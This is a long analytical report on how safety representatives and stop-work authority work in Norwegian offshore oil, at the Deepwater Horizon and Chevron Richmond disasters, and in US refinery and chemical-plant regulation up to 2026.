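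A week is quick for a regulator, but it is a long time for an employer to lose an operation it believes is safe. The disruption here was modest because other helicopters were available. On a platform with no substitute for the halted work, the company and Havtil would presumably be under far more pressure to resolve the halt sooner.

As a condition of its decisions, Havtil required that every worker due to travel in an AW189 have access to another type of helicopter. Vår Energi's representatives had three weeks to appeal to the Ministry of Energy. Stamnes said Havtil was in practice accepting that employees would get tinnitus, and found it hard to understand how that was not a danger to health.

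### After the halt

By 23 July, 20 employees of the two companies were on sick leave after flights in the AW189, and Equinor's occupational health service was following up with 58 people. More reports came in after the summer's modifications, though Havtil now described the overall reduction in cabin noise as considerable.

Fenstad (2026) reported in *Tilsynsansatte ville ikke fly omstridt helikopter* that some Havtil employees asked not to fly in the AW189 in September, but took it from Snorre A because no alternative was available. This was only one trip, but it is embarrassing because Havtil had lifted the halt on the condition that people had access to another helicopter. If its own inspectors could not get one, a contractor's scaffolder probably had little chance.

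On 21 September Havtil notified both companies that it intended to order them to investigate the illnesses and reduce the risk. *Varsler pålegg til Equinor og Vår Energi etter støyutfordringer* (Paulsen and Kvamme, 2026) quotes Havtil's director, Sigve Knudsen, as saying that the number of reported health effects before the modifications was far too high. Havtil also wrote that, given the sick leave, the problem went beyond mild and short-lived symptoms. Stamnes welcomed the short deadline but said that much of what Havtil was asking for had been known before it lifted the halt.

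Equinor then grounded the helicopters itself from 12 October, fourteen weeks after the representatives had first done so. It planned better cabin insulation, sealed air ducts and noise-cancelling headsets, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Equinor setter omstridt helikopter på bakken* (2026). This was close to the representatives' demand in July for a technical solution before flights resumed.

Havtil may still have been right in July. It had to decide whether there was an acute danger that only a halt could avert, and a hazard can justify months of engineering work without meeting that test. The reports of illness are also hard to interpret, because tinnitus has many causes and publicity may have encouraged people to report symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Støy tvang Equinor til helikopterbytte* (2026), Equinor also received 170 reports about the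 replacement helicopter after the grounding, some of them about loud noise. Equinor had told Havtil in June that Leonardo could do more work on the helicopters' hydraulics in October, so pressure from the workforce may not fully explain the timing.

But the case shows a gap in the law. The representatives' belief that there was danger was enough to ground the helicopters at once, but uncertainty about the cause then counted against them because they could not show that the danger was acute. Halting work is a poor way to deal with harm that builds up over months, and the committees that should deal with such harm had not resolved the dispute in May.

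### The Safety Forum and the Regulatory Forum

Section 6-3 deals with one operation at a time. Unions and employers use two national tripartite bodies to discuss wider questions, such as whether risk in the industry is rising and what the rules should require.

The Safety Forum dates from 2000. Unions and employers' associations have seats, the head of Havtil chairs it, and the responsible ministry attends as an observer. It covers safety, emergency preparedness and the working environment, offshore and at petroleum plants on land. Havtil also leads the Regulatory Forum, where a similar mix of members discusses proposed changes to the regulations and how to interpret existing ones.

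Neither forum can issue regulations or give orders to companies, and neither could have overruled Havtil on the AW189. They have influence because the same organisations meet year after year, and because a regulator that ignores a view shared by unions and employers will have a harder time making its rules work.

The forums' members also work from the same figures. In the late 1990s, unions and companies disagreed sharply over whether Norwegian offshore safety was getting worse. The regulator responded with an annual survey of risk, known by its Norwegian initials as RNNP. It counts events that could lead to a major accident, such as gas leaks, loss of control over a well and ships on a collision course, and compiles test results for safety equipment. Every second year it also includes a questionnaire for offshore workers about their working conditions and whether they feel able to raise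 concerns.

RNNP tracks gas leaks separately from injuries, which partly avoids BP's mistake at Texas City. The survey also provides a partial check on the companies' own figures. RNNP cannot measure the risk of a disaster directly, because disasters are too rare, and members of the Safety Forum can still disagree about how to interpret a bad year.

### Strains after 2014

Oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016, and the Norwegian industry cut tens of thousands of jobs. Job cuts make cooperation harder, because workers who expect redundancies have more reason to keep quiet and managers looking for savings have less time for consultation. In the 2015 RNNP questionnaire, workers rated the safety climate worse than they had two years earlier.

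The government set up a working group of unions, employers and officials to examine the situation. In September 2017 the group reported that safety in the industry was still at a high level and that the regulatory system should largely stay as it was, but that cooperation between the parties needed strengthening. It is hard to know how reassuring this is. The agreement between all sides carries some weight, especially because it included unions that had complained about the cuts. But such a group can usually reach only conclusions that all its members will accept, and every member had an interest in keeping a system that gave it a role.

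The Auditor General, who reports to parliament, was more critical. An investigation published in January 2019 found that the regulator's supervision had limited effect in several of the cases examined, and that the regulator should have used stronger measures earlier. This problem can arise in a system built on dialogue, because an inspector who expects to meet the same companies for years may prefer sending another letter to issuing a binding order. In the AW189 case, Havtil had been in discussion with Equinor since at least May but did not announce that it intended to issue orders until late September.

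### How much depends on unions and trust

Legally, a Norwegian safety representative does not need a union. The Act requires elections even at workplaces with no union members, and the power to halt work belongs to the representative personally. The law also provides some protection against retaliation. Employees may report dangers through their representative, and if an employee who has reported a danger produces information suggesting retaliation, the employer must disprove it. This rule would have been useful to British offshore workers who were "not required back".

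The AW189 case suggests that the legal power was enough to start the halt and that the unions mattered more once it had ended. After Havtil's decision, the representatives had no right to keep the helicopters on the ground. Styrke surveyed its members and found nearly 300 who had experienced hearing trouble (Kahrs, 2026, *Equinor setter bråkete helikoptre på bakken*). Styrke and LO, Norway's largest union confederation, which has its own helicopter safety committee, pressed Equinor's management for a solution. Styrke also had people who could read a noise report and speak to national newspapers. A representative without this support might have lost in July and had no other recourse.

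About half of Norwegian employees belong to a union, more than twice the British share. High membership also gives the forums much of their authority, because a union official who accepts a rule in the Regulatory Forum can speak for a large part of the workforce. If few workers belonged to unions, someone would first have to decide who was entitled to represent them in the forums.

Trust is harder to assess. When Vår Energi's representatives halted the company's flights, they praised management in the same document for keeping them informed, so a halt can happen without relations having broken down. But each side needs to believe that the other is using its powers honestly. A company that suspects a halt is a protest will contest it, and workers who see a regulator lift a halt and then find that there is no alternative helicopter may doubt the next assurance they receive. Norway's unions,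 employers and regulator have had decades to build that trust. Another country could copy section 6-3 within a year, but its representatives would not yet have shown that they use the power responsibly, nor would its employers have shown that they tolerate it.

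## Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon and after

Company policy gave stop-work authority to everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Unlike a Norwegian crew, these workers had no elected representatives and no regulator to settle a disagreement. On 20 April 2010 the well they were finishing blew out. Nobody had used the authority that day. The explosions killed 11 workers, the rig sank two days later, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped into the sea over 87 days.

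### Who could have stopped the job

BP was in charge of the Macondo well and hired the rig and its crew from Transocean, a drilling contractor. Another contractor, Halliburton, cemented the well. Of the 126 people aboard, 79 worked for Transocean and 8 for BP, including two visiting managers. BP's communication plan nevertheless made BP responsible for every decision on the rig, where its "well site leaders" represented it.

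All three companies had a stop-work policy. Transocean's required each employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. A BP executive testified that any employee could stop the job at any point over an unaddressed hazard. BOEMRE, the federal offshore regulator at the time, reported in its official investigation, *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), that every witness who testified knew about the authority. Its investigators counted the crew's failure to stop work after multiple warnings as a contributing cause of the blowout, according to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*.

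### The negative pressure test

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was securing the well so that another rig could later bring it into production. Heavy drilling mud had so far held the oil and gas down. The crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater, which would leave the cement at the bottom of the well to hold the oil and gas back. The well had passed two other pressure tests that day, but neither checked the cement.

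In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside it and waits. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays the same. If the pressure rises, oil or gas is probably leaking in.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) describes what happened. Preparations began at about 3 p.m. The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to a depth of 8,367 feet, closed a seal around the pipe to keep out the weight of the mud above, and opened the pipe to release the remaining pressure. They released the pressure three times, and each time it built up again. After the third release it rose from zero to 1,400 pounds per square inch, nearly a hundred times atmospheric pressure. All parties now agree that this reading meant the cement had failed.

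The well site leaders then ordered a second test on the kill line, another pipe connecting the well to the rig, partly because BP had told the regulator that it would use that line. Nothing flowed for 30 minutes. The crew now had a high reading on one pipe and none on the other, although both led to the same well. Some experienced Transocean workers attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", in which mud above the closed seal supposedly pressed down on it and squeezed the fluid below. The Chief Counsel's team considered this implausible on its face, but BP's well site leaders accepted it. At about 7:45 p.m. the rig team concluded that the well had passed. Less than a week after the blowout, one of the two BP leaders was still defending the theory to senior engineers, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*.

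A colleague later testified that Wyman Wheeler, a Transocean drilling supervisor, was convinced something was wrong, but Wheeler's shift ended before the crew settled on an answer. Donald Vidrine, BP's night-shift leader, told investigators that he kept asking about the pressure before he accepted the explanation. Either man could have stopped the job. But the crew had already paused to discuss the reading and run another test, which must have looked like a responsible way to handle it. Stopping the job after that meant rejecting a conclusion shared by BP's leaders and some of the most experienced drillers on the rig. A stop-work policy establishes who may stop a job, but it is little help to a crew that cannot agree on what a pressure reading means.

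The crew went back to replacing mud with seawater and missed several more signs that oil and gas were entering the well. They recognised the problem at 9:42 p.m., too late to prevent the explosions.

### Why nobody called a halt

The crew knew less about the danger than BP's engineers on land did. BOEMRE found that BP had made a series of decisions that added risk, including relying on a single cement barrier, without telling Transocean how the risks were growing. The engineers also changed the procedure for leaving the well at least four times in the last nine days, with no formal risk assessment. On 12 April a well site leader had to ask them for a procedure, writing that "we are in the dark". Robert Kaluza, one of the two leaders on duty on 20 April, had never worked on this rig, and the only information he got from his predecessor was a short email.

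Workers have no reason to stop a job if they don't recognise its hazards, and the crew's ability to recognise hazards was already a concern. In March 2010 Transocean's rig manager wrote to BP that efforts to get workers to identify hazards for themselves had met with little success. That month Lloyd's Register, an inspection company, reviewed Transocean's safety culture at Transocean's request, after what the inspectors called "a series of serious accidents and near hits". The review concluded that front-line crews "don't always know what they don't know".

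The same review asked workers about reprisals. Two inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in interviews and focus groups, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times reporting. Energy Voice reports that 43% of workers across four rigs expressed fear of reprisals for reporting problems, as did about 54% on the Deepwater Horizon. Nearly 40% of those interviewed on the four rigs said company officials investigated past problems only to attribute blame. The Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reports that workers also said they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig".

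If the 54% refers to about 40 people, it represents only about 22 workers. The review also praised the rig for its strong team culture and high trust between crews. Both findings may be true, because people can trust the colleagues they live with and still fear managers onshore. The survey cannot show that fear silenced anyone during the pressure test. The surviving accounts point more towards people persuading themselves that a correct suspicion was wrong.

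Money may have mattered too. Cost-related measures made up 60% of the bonus formula for Transocean's rig employees, and safety made up 20%. Of 13 performance reviews of BP staff involved in Macondo, 12 included cost savings. BOEMRE found no evidence that bonuses directly rewarded Transocean staff for putting off maintenance or downtime, but it thought the mix of incentives could compromise safety. On the day of the blowout, a BP contractor suggested an extra cleaning run in the well. John Guide, who led BP's well team from Houston, replied, "We will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed." An email like that was unlikely to encourage anyone to raise doubts about the pressure test that would cost money to resolve.

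### The rules of 2013

When the well blew out, stop-work authority on American rigs was company policy. In April 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which had taken over offshore safety regulation, made it a legal requirement in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Every offshore operator already needed a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a documented programme for controlling its hazards. The rule added four sections on workers, 250.1930 to 250.1933, which appear under *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

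If a cementing technician on a rig today sees pressure rising during a negative test and tells the crew to stop, section 250.1930 requires the crew to stop immediately. All personnel, including contractors, have the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task if there is an imminent risk or danger. This covers anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Norway's rule is narrower and covers only danger to employees. The operator must train new arrivals in the procedure and review it at every safety meeting.

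Section 250.1931 also requires the operator to designate one person with "ultimate work authority", who makes the final decisions on the facility. This person decides whether the danger has passed and the job can restart, and someone must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The decision stands even if the technician still disagrees.

Section 250.1932 requires an employee participation plan. Management must consult employees on developing and changing the SEMS, write down how "appropriate employees" will take part, and give employees access to the parts relevant to their jobs. Section 250.1933 requires procedures for everyone on board to report unsafe conditions to BSEE, along with a visible notice explaining how. Since 2015, workers have also been able to report near misses confidentially to a federal statistics agency, which publishes the combined data.

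### The Chemical Safety Board's objections

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which also investigated the blowout, thought these rules were a marked improvement but not good enough. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) noted that an operator can "consult" workers just by telling them how it will manage a hazard. Management also chooses which employees are appropriate. American law already had a precedent for letting workers choose. Since 1977, two or more miners have been able to designate a representative, who has the right to request government inspections and take part in them.

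Contractors have the authority to stop work, but the right to consultation covers only the operator's own employees. On the Deepwater Horizon, that would have excluded 118 of the 126 people aboard. On 16 November 2012 an explosion killed three workers on a production platform belonging to Black Elk Energy. All 24 people aboard worked for contractors, so none would have had a right to consultation. BSEE's investigators found that the contractors had not stopped work because they feared losing their jobs. The explosion happened five months before the new rule, but companies had made similar promises in their own stop-work policies for years.

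The CSB also doubted that the promise "without fear of reprisal" would protect anyone. Federal law had no whistleblower protection written specifically for offshore oil workers who reported health and safety violations, although some environmental laws might cover them. House members introduced bills to create it in 2010, 2011 and 2015. A worker dismissed for stopping a job might therefore have no legal way to enforce the promise in the operator's own procedures.

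Another objection was that the rules make stopping work a responsibility as well as a right. Workers may be criticized for stopping a job or blamed for failing to stop one, and the CSB warned that some would try not to notice problems. The official finding on the Deepwater Horizon's crew suggests that this worry was realistic.

The most useful criticism for process safety was the CSB's argument that workers should not need "imminent" danger to stop work. It argued that the loss of a critical barrier should be enough, even if the remaining barriers mean that the danger is not immediate. Under that rule, the Macondo crew would have stopped when the cement failed its test, without anyone having to predict an explosion. Someone would still have had to recognise the failure, which is easier if the crew agrees beforehand on what reading counts as one.

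### A recommendation withdrawn

In April 2016 the CSB recommended that BSEE require elected safety representatives and safety committees on every staffed offshore facility. Representatives would be able to issue an enforceable stop-work order and take an unresolved dispute to the regulator, which would have to respond promptly. The CSB also wanted an annual tripartite forum and an effective way for workers to seek redress for retaliation.

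BSEE replied in March 2017 that it had no legal authority to do this, that the Department of Labor normally handled unions and retaliation, that the Coast Guard also had authority over offshore safety, and that existing rules already resembled parts of the proposal. The board accepted this analysis and in November 2017 closed the recommendation as probably addressed to the wrong recipient, while insisting that worker participation was vital (CSB, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2017). Barab (2017), in *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*, reports that the vote was 3 to 1, with Rick Engler dissenting. BSEE's lack of legal authority is a good reason to ask Congress or another agency instead, but it doesn't show that elected representatives are unnecessary.

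According to a CSB memo, board members also asked whether the investigation's evidence supported the recommendation. The question was fair, because an elected driller would probably have heard the bladder theory from the same respected colleagues and might well have believed it. A representative could have been more useful earlier in the month, by asking why the procedure kept changing and who had assessed the risks. Even then, the British experience suggests that election alone would not have removed the fear of losing a job.

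Industry bodies put more emphasis on the individual. *Stop Work Authority*, from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil and gas trade association, tells workers they have a "personal responsibility" for their own safety and that of the people around them. In 2012, drilling contractors objected to BSEE's plan to cite them directly for safety violations, arguing that it did not fit how the industry divided responsibility. Teaching personal responsibility is reasonable, but it leaves a worker to confront a supervisor alone.

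### How workers use the authority

There is little public evidence on how often offshore workers stop a job, or on whether contractors do so less often than operators' employees. Section 250.1930 requires a written record of the decision to restart, but does not require operators to send it to BSEE. Even a count of stoppages would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that the platform is safe or that workers are afraid to stop a job.

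Companies have mostly tried to encourage workers to stop unsafe work through written policies and assertiveness training. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) cites a focus-group study which found that these measures do not necessarily address the most common influences on the decision to stop, and that stopping can take different forms. The Deepwater Horizon's crew fits the second finding fairly well, since they interrupted their work for a second test without anyone formally calling a halt.

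Local habits may matter too. At a US National Academies workshop in Houston on whether offshore workers feel able to speak up or stop a job, one speaker said that workers in the Gulf of Mexico tended not to question authority. The speaker linked this to a mostly local workforce, many of whom had never worked in the industry elsewhere. This was one person's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that a written right to stop work has the same effect everywhere.

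### The rules in 2026

All four sections were still in force on 14 August 2026 and had not been amended since 2013. In June 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated the industry standards that the offshore regulations cite. It changed several neighbouring sections but not these four.

A larger revision may follow. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned rule, SEMS III, that would adopt a newer industry standard, cover the cybersecurity of offshore control systems and update the audit requirements. The agenda does not mention elected representatives or a right to appeal to the regulator. It also includes a proposal that every future offshore regulation expire after five years unless the Interior Department extends it, so the powers of any elected representatives BSEE created might need regular renewal.

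## Employee participation in American refineries and chemical plants

A federal rule has required American refineries and chemical plants to involve employees in process safety since 1992, about two decades before the offshore rules that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. After a refinery fire in 2012 showed how little the federal rule guaranteed, California adopted a much stronger one.

### The federal standard of 1992

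The rule comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas, but excludes oil and gas drilling. Its three-sentence participation clause, paragraph (c), requires employers to write a plan for employee participation and to consult "employees and their representatives" on process hazard analyses and the rest of the process safety programme. They must also give both groups access to those analyses and all other information the standard requires employers to produce.

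A process hazard analysis is a structured study of what could go wrong in a unit and what would happen if its safeguards failed. A team carries it out and must update it at least every five years. One member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of the process being studied. The standard gives workers no right to choose this employee, who could be an engineer or a supervisor instead of an operator. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations "in a timely manner" and document how it did so.

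The standard gives workers no general power to stop a process. Its closest provision requires written operating procedures to state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. The participation clause also contains nothing on inspections by representatives, paid time off or a safety committee, all of which British offshore workers have had since 1989.

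In a letter interpreting the standard, OSHA (1993) explained that the consultation clause repeats language Congress used in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. OSHA expected each employer to think carefully about how to involve its workforce, but let the employer choose the method. One plant could presumably comply by asking operators to mark up a draft hazard analysis, and another by inviting comments at a shift meeting.

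### Ten years of warnings about a pipe

On 6 August 2012 a pipe carrying hot oil from a distillation column ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, which employed about 1,200 people. Sulfur compounds in the oil had thinned the steel, a process called sulfidation corrosion. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than similar steel with more silicon, and in a refinery built before 1985 the same line may contain both kinds. The only reliable way to find a dangerously thin piece of pipe is to check every piece.

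According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), a few of Chevron's own specialists recommended several times in the ten years before the fire that the refinery either inspect every component of the pipe that later ruptured or replace it with one made of a more resistant steel. In September 2009, metallurgists at Chevron's technology company issued a formal report recommending full inspections of pipes like this one, which their ranking system placed in the highest priority group.

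The refinery routed these recommendations through the group that planned its turnarounds, the periodic shutdowns for major maintenance. In 2007 and again in 2011, that group turned down requests to replace the section that later failed. Its criteria favoured work that measurements showed to be urgent, and the measurements suggested that the pipe would last until 2016. But inspectors had historically taken those measurements on fittings with more silicon. Nobody had measured the 52-inch piece that burst, which had almost no silicon.

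In 2007 the unit's manager did approve a full inspection of the line, but Chevron fitted experimental sensors to only a small part of it, which did not include the weak piece. When the sensors proved unreliable, nobody inspected the line by hand.

Staff could have appealed the rejected replacements to the unit's manager, but never did. In early 2012 a corporate specialist found that the refinery was not following the metallurgists' advice, but discussed this only with inspection and reliability staff, who had no power to order the work. Management reviewed 26 process safety indicators every week, but none tracked whether the refinery had acted on this advice.

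Most of these warnings came from inspectors and metallurgists, although East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* reports that management had also rejected recommendations from refinery workers. Operators had certainly objected to a similar hazard in April 2010, when a pipe carrying hot jet fuel began to leak in another unit. They raised serious concerns about keeping the unit running, but it ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse.

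### The leak

At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August, an operator on a routine round found a puddle of what looked like diesel. Oil was dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet overhead, at about 40 drops a minute. The operator saw that there was no way to isolate the pipe while the unit was running. The supervisors who came to look considered the leak serious but too small to justify a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department.

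Over the next two and a half hours, about 40 people gathered at the leak. Inspectors told them the pipe was thinning but, based on recent data, should last several more years. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as the pipe rubbing against a support, and decided to strip off the insulation to find the hole. The oil was nearly 640°F, hot enough to catch fire in air without a spark, but some of the firefighters believed it was about 130°F.

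They first pulled at the insulation with a hooked pole, but stopped when the pipe itself moved. Contractors then built a scaffold under the leak, and two firefighters climbed it to cut away the metal covering. They kept working after white vapour began to escape, and oil-soaked insulation then burst into flames a few feet from them. The crew put out the fire, used their hoses to blast away more insulation, and found that oil was now spraying from the pipe. Several managers then decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours.

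A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. Eighteen escaped just before it ignited, and the other, a firefighter in a fire engine, got out through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees suffered minor injuries. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from the surrounding towns sought medical treatment, mostly for breathing problems, sore throats and headaches, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

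### Why nobody stopped the unit

Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority to stop unsafe work. Several people at the leak were uneasy about removing the insulation, and some recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally used that authority. One employee suggested shutting down and then walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator. Another asked whether they should rethink the job, and a manager replied that it was an emergency. The employee gave up and later told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

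Chevron's staff surveys had already shown some signs of this. In 2008, 95% of operators and mechanics said they would like to be able to stop unsafe work by anyone at any time, but only 68% said they did so. The share who thought that stopping work could get people into trouble rose from 7% in 2008 to 12% in 2010. Among managers and engineers, the share willing to stop anyone's unsafe work fell from 77% to 64%. The CSB called this fall statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than the rise in fear among operators, because only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008 and an ordinary comparison of the two samples suggests that the fall could be due to chance.

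Chevron's workers successfully used the authority against everyday dangers, such as a colleague working at height without proper precautions. The CSB found that it failed when the problem was a leak or a process upset, where people disagree about the risk and the remedy is to shut down a whole unit. The Macondo crew's discussion of the pressure test had gone much the same way. Workers often stay silent even about visible hazards. In a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, respondents said they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw.

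The board concluded that a company should not rely on stop-work authority as a safeguard against major accidents, because workers have to use it under stress after everything else has failed. It preferred rules that specify in advance when to shut down. Chevron has since adopted a leak protocol that would require a shutdown in the same circumstances. The value of written rules is probably the most useful lesson from Richmond, because an operator who has one needs only to recognise the leak and does not have to persuade 40 colleagues. However, such rules work only for failures that somebody has anticipated.

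### California's refinery rule

By April 2013, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) was calling for more worker involvement in refinery safety, the trade magazine ISHN reported. The CSB's later request to California, recorded in its *Status Change Summary*, would have come close to the Norwegian system. Elected representatives at refineries would have had a legal role "that goes beyond consultation" in hazard analyses, investigations and audits. Workers and their representatives could have stopped work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator intervened.

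California's 2017 rule covers only petroleum refineries. According to Stein, it requires each refinery to have a written plan for involving employees in analysing hazards and in managing changes to processes and to the organisation. The plan must also cover employees' access to documents and their use of stop-work procedures. The rule is much more specific than the federal standard about who takes part. Where workers have a union, the union may choose the employees who sit on hazard analysis and investigation teams, so management can no longer pick people it expects to agree with it.

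The stop-work provision has three levels. Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any worker may also recommend shutting down a process because of a process safety hazard. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may shut it down. This restriction is reasonable because a badly handled shutdown can itself be dangerous and the operator knows how to do it safely. But it means most workers can only recommend a shutdown, which several people at Richmond had in effect already done. If the operator in charge disagrees, the process keeps running, and the rule does not require a regulator to settle the dispute, whereas in Norway Havtil does so.

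The rule would probably have helped more in the years before the leak. It lets workers report hazards anonymously and requires the employer to answer written reports in writing within 30 days. If a worker had reported the uninspected pipe, someone would have had to give a reason, under their own name, for leaving it in service. That person might have cited the same misleading thickness data, but a union representative on the hazard analysis team could have asked where the inspectors had taken their measurements.

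### The EPA's rule of 2024

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of the same sites as OSHA, but its aim is to protect the surrounding community. Its Risk Management Program applies to more than 10,000 facilities, including chemical plants. Until 2024 the programme's participation clause was nearly identical to OSHA's.

The agency then issued a rule called *Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention*, which took several ideas from California. J. J. Keller's *68.83 Employee participation* (2024) reproduces the opening of the new clause. The rule adds requirements to tell employees each year where to find the participation plan, train them in what it contains, and give them a way to report hazards anonymously. It also adds stop-work procedures at sites in Program 3, the most demanding tier of the Risk Management Program, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA's Proposal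 to Change the Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Rule* (2026). As in California, employees can refuse a task and recommend a shutdown, but the shutdown itself is left to the operator in charge.

On 10 May 2024, the day the rule took effect, industry groups asked the agency to reconsider and suspend it. The agency refused that December, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. Three months later, under a new president, it announced that it would reconsider the rule. The proposal it published on 24 February 2026 would drop the training requirement, anonymous reporting and stop-work authority, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Stein says that the proposal would remove the rule's worker participation provisions, which slightly overstates the change, because the written plan and the annual notice would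 remain, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Two of the main arguments against the 2024 rule are that it duplicates OSHA's standard and that it imposes costs without evidence of benefit. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) adopts both arguments. The agency estimates that the whole proposal, which covers employee participation and 13 other subjects, would save companies roughly $240 million a year.

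The duplication argument is fair for some of the consultation duties but weak for stop-work authority and anonymous reporting, which OSHA's participation clause does not provide for. The agency also objects that no specific data show that the current rules would reduce or have reduced accidental releases. But companies do not yet have to comply with the new participation duties, so those duties cannot have produced any data. Supporters therefore have to rely on evidence from other systems.

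The 2024 rule remains law for now. Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply with its participation provisions, and the EPA aims to finish rewriting them before then, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* (2026). The agency extended the comment period on its proposal to 11 May 2026 and received about 31,000 comments. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) described a final rule as likely before the end of the year. On 21 October, the rule did not appear in the White House's *Executive Order Review Search Results*, which lists regulations awaiting review, usually one of the last steps before publication. If the agency neither finishes the new rule by the May deadline nor postpones the deadline, chemical plants will have to introduce stop-work procedures that the agency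 is trying to abolish.

The programme's requirements have changed direction under each new president since 2017. A plant manager might reasonably wait to see which requirements survive before training anyone, and workers would be unwise to rely on a right that could disappear after the next election.

### What the United Steelworkers have bargained for

Union contracts can provide what federal law does not. In 2022, the safety department of the United Steelworkers (USW), the main union in American refineries, published a guide called *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, which Stein cites. The title suggests that the union considered company policies inadequate and that many of its contracts still lacked a satisfactory stop-work clause.

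Contracts have also addressed conditions that make accidents more likely. In 2015 the USW struck at a number of refineries, partly over fatigue, staffing and the use of contractors. The settlement provided for a review of staffing and workloads, with union safety personnel taking part at each site. A tired crew is less likely to notice a hazard, so these provisions may matter as much to process safety as a right to halt work.

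A contract clause has an advantage over a company policy because someone outside the company can enforce it. If a refinery disciplines an operator for stopping a job, the union can file a grievance and usually take it to an independent arbitrator. An operator relying on a policy may be able to appeal only to the company. Contracts also last for a fixed number of years whoever is president, though the union may have to give up something else to keep the clause in the next contract.

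It is hard to tell how common strong clauses are, because the union and each refinery settle many details in local agreements. The clauses also cover only the workers the union represents, so the contractors who built the scaffold at Richmond could not have used one in the USW's contract with Chevron. Having a union also does not guarantee that workers will use their authority, since the USW represented the refinery's operators at the time of the fire.

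### Plants with no union

The federal standard applies whether or not a plant has a union. But at a plant without one, "employees and their representatives" may in practice mean only employees, and management decides how to consult them and which of them joins the hazard analysis team. An employer that creates a permanent body to speak for the workforce also takes a legal risk, because American labour law bars committees that employers dominate.

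Where refinery workers have no union, California's rule requires the employer to consult them and set up a procedure for selecting employee representatives. This gives workers some say in who speaks for them, but management still has considerable influence over the procedure, and a representative selected this way has no union to support them if the company ignores their advice.

A worker at a non-union plant who wants to halt a dangerous process must rely mainly on company policy. Federal law gives workers a narrow right to refuse a task that threatens death or serious injury, but refusing does not stop the process for anyone else. The EPA's 2024 rule would fill some of this gap because its stop-work and reporting provisions do not depend on a union contract. Repealing the rule would probably hurt non-union workers most, since United Steelworkers members could still try to bargain for the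 same protections.

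## Whether safety representation reduces accidents

The EPA objected that no data show its participation rules prevent accidents, and it is fair to ask whether any system of safety representation does. HSE's 2010 inspections of British platforms did not address this question. Researchers have mostly compared injury rates at workplaces with and without unions or safety committees, with mixed results. The strongest positive evidence comes from American coal mines, where unions seem to have reduced deaths and serious injuries. There is much less evidence on explosions and other major accidents, and most of it describes what representatives do rather than how many accidents they prevent.

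### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose a researcher finds that unionised factories record more injuries than other factories. Two explanations are more likely than unions making the work more dangerous. The first is selection. Foundry workers have more reason to join a union than office workers, so unions may be common in places that were already dangerous. The second is reporting. Someone who strains their back at a non-union plant may not report it for fear of the boss, while a union member files a claim, so the union plant records a higher injury rate even if the same number of people get hurt.

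Major accidents pose a different problem because they are too rare for researchers to compare their rates reliably. If every refinery had a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and safety representatives halved that chance, a researcher following 100 refineries for ten years would expect an average of one explosion without representatives and 0.5 with them. The chance of seeing no explosions would be 37% without representatives and 61% with them, so a decade of data could not reliably reveal even this large a benefit.

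Researchers therefore tend to count ordinary injuries, which can fall while the risk of an explosion does not, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery. Gas leaks and other warning signs, which Norway's RNNP survey counts, would be a better measure. But the main statistical studies of representation rely on injuries, deaths or inspections.

### The claim that committees halve injuries

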